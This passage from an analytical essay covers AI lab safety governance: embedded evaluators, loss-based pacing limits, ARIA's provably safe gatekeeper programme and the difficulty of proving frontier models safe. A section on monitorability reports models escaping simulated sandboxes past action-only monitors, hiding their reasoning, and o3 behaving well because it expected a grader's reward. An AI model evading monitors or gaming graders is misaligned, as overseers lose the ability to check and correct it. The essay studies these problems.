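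The prospect of new laws probably mattered less in September because the president preferred self-regulation, although a growing number of American lawmakers were calling for them. California was a more serious threat. It sued OpenAI in the week that the company named its assessors, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit could not have prompted the programme, which OpenAI had been negotiating since at least October, but the company may have expected legal trouble.

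Most likely, the incidents made both labs willing to admit evaluators, and Amodei's essay influenced when OpenAI promised to do so and how much it promised. Without the essay, OpenAI might well have expanded its pilot anyway, but critics would have had no promise of employee-like access to hold the company to.

Hosting evaluators also burdens a lab much less than a delay would. The lab has to provide desks, computers and some of its employees' time, and it risks leaks, but it can keep training and releasing models while the evaluators work. In the two-lab model, t is small and d is close to zero, so even a slight gain in reputation makes the measure worthwhile. The example is therefore little evidence of whether rivals would copy a measure that slowed them down.

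### Pretraining loss as a shared limit

In November OpenAI set an example of its own by publishing its record of pretraining loss. Language models first train by predicting text, one token at a time. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of p, its loss on that token is −log p. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over text the model hasn't seen, and a lower number means better predictions. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, and its logarithm equals the loss.

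In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports losses on the company's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% at a loss of 0.76.

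Pachocki argues that new abilities keep appearing as loss falls, though nobody knows in advance which ones, and he expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. So he proposes that labs agree on a limit, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Labs could use the same measure no matter how much of their research AI does. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

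Microsoft soon followed by testing its own base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission, and reported a loss of 0.819. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, though he thought the legal restrictions after its share sale might delay it until 14 December. Anthropic published its curve on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was responding "in kind".

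Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but objected to relying on the measure as a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. He compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's capability index, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
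|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that it could push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to pursue high scores. Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure doesn't capture progress outside pretraining and wanted to combine it with other measures.

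Kaplan would combine tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of how much AI is speeding up research, embedded auditors, and a waiting period before a lab uses a new model to build its successor. So the two labs agree that they need a shared limit but not on what to measure. Neither has agreed to a numerical limit, though both have published curves.

### Which steps were imitation and which were agreement

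The table sorts the main steps by how they came about.

| Date in 2026 | Step | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic promises embedded evaluators | One lab acting alone |
| 12 September | OpenAI promises the same | Imitation, after earlier pilot work |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Agreement without penalties |
| 15 October | METR starts work inside Anthropic | Anthropic's own promise, and the accord |
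| 16 November | OpenAI names four assessors | OpenAI's earlier promise, and the accord |
| 22 November | OpenAI publishes its loss curve | One lab acting alone |
| By 4 December | Microsoft, then Anthropic, publish loss figures | Imitation |

Labs imitated each other quickly, even when this gave competitors useful information, as OpenAI's loss curve does by showing where it stands. Anthropic followed OpenAI here, so the lab best known for caution doesn't always set the example. But every step in the table concerns what outsiders can check or learn, and none commits a lab to train its models more slowly.

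### Whether leading does more harm than good

While Amodei was asking the industry to slow down, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That pace makes it harder to dismiss his admission that a leading lab speeds up the whole field, much as ChatGPT pushed Google to move faster.

His defence is that Anthropic should be judged against a world without it. Many companies can build powerful AI, and he thinks the danger depends heavily on how they do it, so a careful lab that others imitate can reduce the danger. He thinks stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build it first and the world would lose great benefits. He acknowledges many mistakes but believes the company's record supports the strategy.

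Part of the disagreement is about how safe a race to the top can make AI. Mowshowitz says that Amodei's strategy makes sense only if good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks very small, and that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. If Amodei is right, persuading every lab to work as carefully as Anthropic would solve most of the problem. Mowshowitz believes he is wrong, in which case rivals that copied Anthropic would still be building dangerous systems. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would find out in time.

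The value of lost time is also in dispute. Amodei writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A critic could argue, by the same reasoning, that any months Anthropic's progress has already taken away increased the risk. But Amodei also thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too simple to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He says studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, Anthropic did little harm by speeding up the field in its early years, since safety researchers could not yet have used the time well.

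The same answer is also a reason not to lead now. If today's models are the "gold mine of insight" that Amodei describes, losing a month in 2026 does more harm than losing one in 2023. He concedes that a lab in second place could still influence its rivals, though less strongly. It would also do less to speed them up.

The loss of influence may be modest for measures that are easy to adopt and easy to see. OpenAI was probably not responding to Anthropic's rank when it matched a promise about evaluators, and Anthropic published its loss curve even though OpenAI had fewer paying businesses by Ramp's count. It is harder to say whether leading labs would adopt a demanding safeguard because a weaker competitor had it. Neither side can prove its case, because nobody can measure how much slower AI would have advanced without Anthropic, but Amodei's argument about time suggests that the reasons for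 staying in front have weakened relative to the reasons against it.

### Why Amodei wants laws and joint limits

Amodei proposes that the leading labs slow down together. He argues that this would give them time for safety work without giving up their commercial position or the United States' lead. A lab that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and the same delay sets it back further as AI research speeds up. At the rate METR measured, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a delay of about 11 weeks would have before October 2025.

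Outsiders also have trouble confirming that a lab has slowed at all. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date of the training run it postponed, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to go ahead. Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and it released new models in September and November as usual. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that the delay is probably real because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which gives readers a better reason to believe in the delay than Amodei's essay does.

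Embedded evaluators could confirm such dates, but they can't make a lab keep to them. A law could do that, bind companies that have promised nothing, and allow cooperation that is now risky. Amodei says some forms of coordination on pacing are "legally challenging" and need government support. He is presumably referring to competition law, which also kept American carmakers from sharing their work on airbags.

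In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress to set minimum standards and let states go further in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees. Amodei's proposals would make Anthropic's voluntary steps mandatory for every frontier lab and, in some cases, stricter. For example, a lab would have to wait longer before using a new model to build its successor.

Congress and the president may not agree. The Indian Express reports that Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with the call to slow down. Both signed the accord, which says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense but doesn't say when.

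## Programmes to build a system that is provably safe and useful

Amodei and Pachocki both want labs to slow down until they understand their models better. Some researchers hope to make slowing down easier by building an AI system that does valuable work and comes with a proof of safety that anyone can check. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, has committed £59 million to one such programme, Safeguarded AI. Anthropic hoped to set an example while selling its products, whereas ARIA set out to build one directly with public money.

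### How a gatekeeper would work

David Dalrymple, a software engineer who became the programme's first director, objected to how labs check their models. Labs try a limited set of questions, or ask skilled testers to provoke bad behaviour, and then release the model to people who will use it in other ways. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only within limits that a computer had proved it would respect.

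A later essay, Dalrymple's *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025), applies the idea to a power grid. The steps would be roughly these:

1. Engineers and AI assistants write a mathematical model of the grid, including its physical limits and the ways supply and demand can change. People review every change to the model.
2. They write down what counts as safe in equations, such as a minimum voltage or a number of minutes of backup power that the grid must always have.
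3. A training process turns a frontier model into a controller that does only this job and is easier to verify.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller will stay within the limits, and writes it out as a certificate.
5. A small program, which people have already proved correct, checks the certificate. The operators install the controller only if it passes.
6. While the controller runs, monitors check that the real grid still matches the model.

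The guarantee would usually be a bound on a probability. For every starting condition that the model allows,

P(unsafe outcome) ≤ p

In one of Dalrymple's sample specifications, the unsafe outcome is that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing, and p is 1 in 10,000. Tests can't establish a claim about every starting condition, because there are infinitely many.

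The AI systems that find the proofs don't have to be trustworthy. Finding a proof is hard, but checking one is quick and mechanical, so a false proof would fail the check. People do have to trust the model of the grid and the definition of harm. If the engineers forgot that a heatwave can overheat a transformer, there could still be a blackout even though the proof was valid.

### What the proof was supposed to be worth

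Dalrymple accepted that a safe system achieves nothing if people prefer a less safe one. The programme therefore aimed to beat existing methods in at least one industry where full use of the technology would be worth billions of pounds. The candidates included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

Buyers in all these fields have little use for an unreliable system. Researchers on *SAGEflex*, an ARIA-funded grid project at the University of Oxford, say that the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting AI methods that work well elsewhere. Britain's grid operator spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand, so there is money to save. If a safety proof opened a market that had been closed to AI, the alignment tax there would be negative, as it was for RLHF.

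ARIA also hoped to influence the race between frontier developers. An appendix to Dalrymple's thesis describes two players who each choose between mainstream AI and a safe path. On the safe path, a player uses superhuman AI only inside systems with guarantees until the most dangerous period is over. Dalrymple assumes a 50% chance of catastrophe from mainstream AI and 0.6% from the safe path. A safe player has only a 5% chance of beating a mainstream one, and a player who loses to a mainstream winner gets 10% of the value of winning.

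In the scenario Dalrymple hoped for, the dangerous period lasts ten years, during which safe systems earn 16.9% of what unrestricted AI would. The table gives a player's expected payoff, where 1 is the value of winning with mainstream AI and avoiding catastrophe.

| | Rival goes safe | Rival goes mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Go safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Go mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by matching the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. A player should choose the safe option only if it thinks the other is at least 57% likely to do so too. In the two-lab model, by contrast, a lab's best choice never depends on what its rival does. A successful demonstration would make an agreement attractive, but the players would still have to reach one. Dalrymple called this the programme's "most aspirational" route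 to influence, and imagined countries checking certificates from each other's AI systems against international rules.

Profit matters little in this game. When both players choose safe AI, about 0.59 of each player's 0.66 payoff comes from the years after the dangerous period, when they can use AI freely. Even if safe systems earned nothing for ten years, two safe players would get 0.59 each, while a player who switched to mainstream AI would get 0.50.

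Beliefs about danger matter far more. With the other numbers unchanged, a player who puts the chance of catastrophe from mainstream AI below about 34% will race even if its rival chooses the safe approach. A lab that puts the risk below that level could therefore accept everything ARIA hoped to prove and still have no reason to change its behaviour.

The players' choices also depend on how long they expect the safe path to take. According to a chart in Dalrymple's August 2024 revision, the prevailing view is that it would take 30 years of work and that safe systems would earn 3% of what unrestricted AI would. With those expectations, both players would rather race than take the safe path together. A successful programme was supposed to change the expectations to 13 years and 6%, which is just enough to make the game a stag hunt.

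### From power grids to cybersecurity

The programme started in mid-2024. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists 22 projects on the underlying mathematics. In April 2025, nine teams began preparing industrial applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Researchers at AstraZeneca worked on simulating drug manufacturing, and others at Lindus Health worked on designing clinical trials. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work.

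ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit organisation that would train AI systems to write the models and proofs. It cancelled this plan in November 2025, just before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have rejected every applicant. Frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. The money went to the programme's software tools instead.

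ARIA then also dropped the second round of industrial applications. It had wanted to show a safer way to supply powerful AI than a general chat service, hoping that developers might not make the riskiest systems openly available. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that progress in frontier AI had proved this hope wrong.

Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple and rewrote the programme's thesis in May 2026. The new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, says that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society harder to harm. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove important software and hardware secure. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The teams were to work in eight-week sprints, and independent experts were to attack the results of each sprint. ARIA has not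 reported a gatekeeper running any real grid or factory. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

The change of course shows how hard it is for a slow demonstration to influence a fast industry. It doesn't show that the original idea was wrong, because no proof failed. While ARIA was trying to reduce the cost of building safely, the labs' general models became more capable and reached customers without gatekeepers. In an interview early in 2026, reported in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple said that the science required to rely on advanced AI was unlikely to arrive in time "given the economic pressure". He thought controlling the damage was the next best thing.

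The tools might still influence the labs. ARIA plans to release them for free, and Dalrymple expects frontier labs to train models with them. A model can often cheat on a test of its code, but cheating is much harder when a program checks for a proof that covers every case. This training would give labs models that reason better, a good commercial reason to adopt the tools. But ARIA, like the researchers who developed RLHF, could then end up speeding up the labs it hoped to make safer.

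Dalrymple's first thesis proposed keeping most of the machine-learning techniques secret, because a method for building AI that reliably meets any specification would also work for harmful specifications. Rivals couldn't have copied those techniques from the demonstration even if they had wanted to.

### LawZero and Safe Superintelligence

Two other organisations have the same broad goal. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is developing Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail for other companies' agents, estimating the chance that an action will cause harm and blocking the action if the chance is too high. Such an estimate is weaker than a proof, but it could apply to far more situations than a mathematical model of one power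 grid.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. in June 2024. The company promised to build only one product, a safe AI system far more capable than people, and to protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product. The valuation could reflect a large premium for safety, but it may simply reflect investors' confidence in Sutskever.

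| Project | What success would show | To whom | How it would change other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, 2024 plan | AI with a proof of safety can do valuable industrial work | Scientists, governments and labs | An agreement to use only such systems |
| Safeguarded AI since 2026 | AI can prove important software secure | Software makers and infrastructure operators | Little direct change, though labs could use the tools |
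| LawZero | An AI without goals can judge whether an agent's action is dangerous | Labs and governments | Labs add the guardrail by choice or because a law requires it |
| Safe Superintelligence | Extremely capable AI can be safe | Everybody, but only once it exists | Rivals copy the method, if the company shares it |

Of these programmes, Safe Superintelligence's depends most on a demonstration effect and is the least likely to produce one in time. A company that releases nothing until it has finished can't influence its rivals' products before then. Sutskever seemed to recognise this in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, when he said he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually. He also predicted that AI companies would become much more careful once their systems felt powerful. If he is right, a frightening product may change those companies' behaviour more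 than a safe one would.

### Proof, test results and expert judgement

People who call a system "demonstrably safe" may be relying on very different kinds of evidence. One kind is a proof, which covers every case within its assumptions and which a sceptic can check without trusting whoever produced it. But to conclude that the system is safe, the sceptic also has to accept that the assumptions describe the real world.

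Test results come from the real system but cover only a sample of cases. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting Dalrymple's limit of 1 in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 tests without a failure. But this holds only if the tests resemble later use. Waymo's miles on city streets, for instance, were poor evidence about freeways.

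Expert judgement can account for things that are hard to count, such as how well a lab investigates its mistakes. Embedded evaluators mostly provide this kind of evidence. It can persuade people who trust the experts, but sceptics cannot independently check it, especially if the lab has removed the most informative details.

### Why nobody can show that a frontier model is safe

A proof of safety for a general model isn't yet possible, even in principle, because nobody has written the specification. Engineers can list the voltages a grid controller must avoid because its job is limited. A general agent might write software, advise a patient or negotiate a contract, so the specification would have to define harm in all these situations, and the mathematical model would have to include the people involved.

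Tests of general models have a different problem, because good results on one set of tests are weak evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic trains Claude to have a certain character, which should guide it in situations that nobody tested. But *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Good results are even weaker evidence if a model behaves well because it expects a grader to reward it, as the late version of o3 did.

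Developers can instead watch what an agent does and stop it if it misbehaves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers often monitor one AI model with another, which reads the first model's actions and written reasoning.

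Monitoring AI systems is becoming harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In one set of tests, the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed environments for running software). Recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

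The labs' own results agree. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These findings are more credible because each company was reporting on its own flagship model.

This evidence does not show that today's models are likely to cause a catastrophe. AISI concludes that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended, and one agent misbehaved during the institute's own testing. Even if a lab built a general model that was safe in every situation, it could not prove this to a sceptic, and a careless rival could show customers much the same evidence. The argument for a race to the top depends on outsiders being able to tell the safe lab from the careless one. They cannot do this for the most serious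 risks, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that it is getting harder.

Better methods may reverse this. Lindsey's team now concentrates on inspecting a model's internal activity, which could reveal intentions that the model never writes down. AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Governments could also help outsiders check what labs tell them. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in November 2026, lists independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in British AI rules. An inspector with legal powers could see more than a customer can, but would face the same scientific problem.

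### The falling cost of proof

Ordinary software has become much easier to check, even as general models have become harder. The best-known example of the older approach is seL4, the core of an operating system. Ammann writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that people took about 27 person-years to verify its 9,300 lines of code. That rate, roughly 340 lines per person per year, was far too slow for most companies.

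AI now does much of the work of writing software and proving it correct. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, standard models wrote code with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In early 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer, and to prove that decompressing a file always restores the original exactly.

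The largest example so far appeared in October 2026 on the research page of Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Claude sometimes had to repair bugs first. One proof, for a RISC-V chip library, shows that test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size, provided the programs do only one thing at a time.

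The proof covers every input in the range, which no amount of testing could do, but it does not cover larger inputs or programs that do several things at once. It also does not show that the library gives the right answers. More generally, Ammann argues that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, which are still hard to get right for a real system.

Buyers of this kind of software may soon be able to tell almost perfectly whether it is safe. A bank could demand a certificate with every update and check it without trusting the supplier. That would show safety even more clearly than SawStop's hot dog demonstration, and competition might then spread verified software without a law.

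Making proofs easier to produce wouldn't make the AI that wrote them any easier to verify. Claude can prove things about a compression library because people can say exactly what the library should do, but easier proofs don't supply a definition of good behaviour for Claude itself. They could still strengthen the barriers around Claude. A formally verified sandbox would leave an agent fewer software flaws to escape through, though it couldn't stop the agent from misusing access that its owners had deliberately given it. A lab would have a commercial reason to want such a sandbox, since an agent that broke into other companies' systems would hurt its business.

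### Safe power grids and general agents

Suppose ARIA's original plan had worked and a provably safe AI was running Britain's grid. A lab that sells general agents would lose few customers to it, because someone who wants help with programming can't use a grid controller. ARIA looked for applications with benefits in the hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Even if a supplier could keep £500 million a year, that would be less than 1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which had reached $81 billion by the end of October 2026.

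The lab might even gain customers, because Dalrymple's design uses frontier models to write the mathematical model, search for the proof and provide the starting point for the controller. A successful gatekeeper would therefore increase demand for frontier models, including ones that nobody could prove safe. Safe and unsafe systems could both sell well, as they do in the table-saw market, but here the unsafe systems would also be used to build the safe ones.

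A narrow demonstration could have a wider effect because many businesses want to give general agents more responsibility but don't dare to. If grid operators got used to guarantees, hospitals and banks might start asking for them. Labs could respond by having a general agent suggest actions and a verified controller carry out only those within proven limits. This would protect people who never bought the agent, and the lab could go on selling the same model. This seems the most plausible way for a narrow demonstration to influence a general lab, because the lab would gain a new market without having to slow down.

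Regulators could go further and let AI control a grid only through a verified system. This rule would bind every lab that wanted the business, but only when its AI was controlling a grid. The same model could still help an attacker find a way into the grid's computers, or help its developer build a more capable successor, without passing through a gatekeeper.
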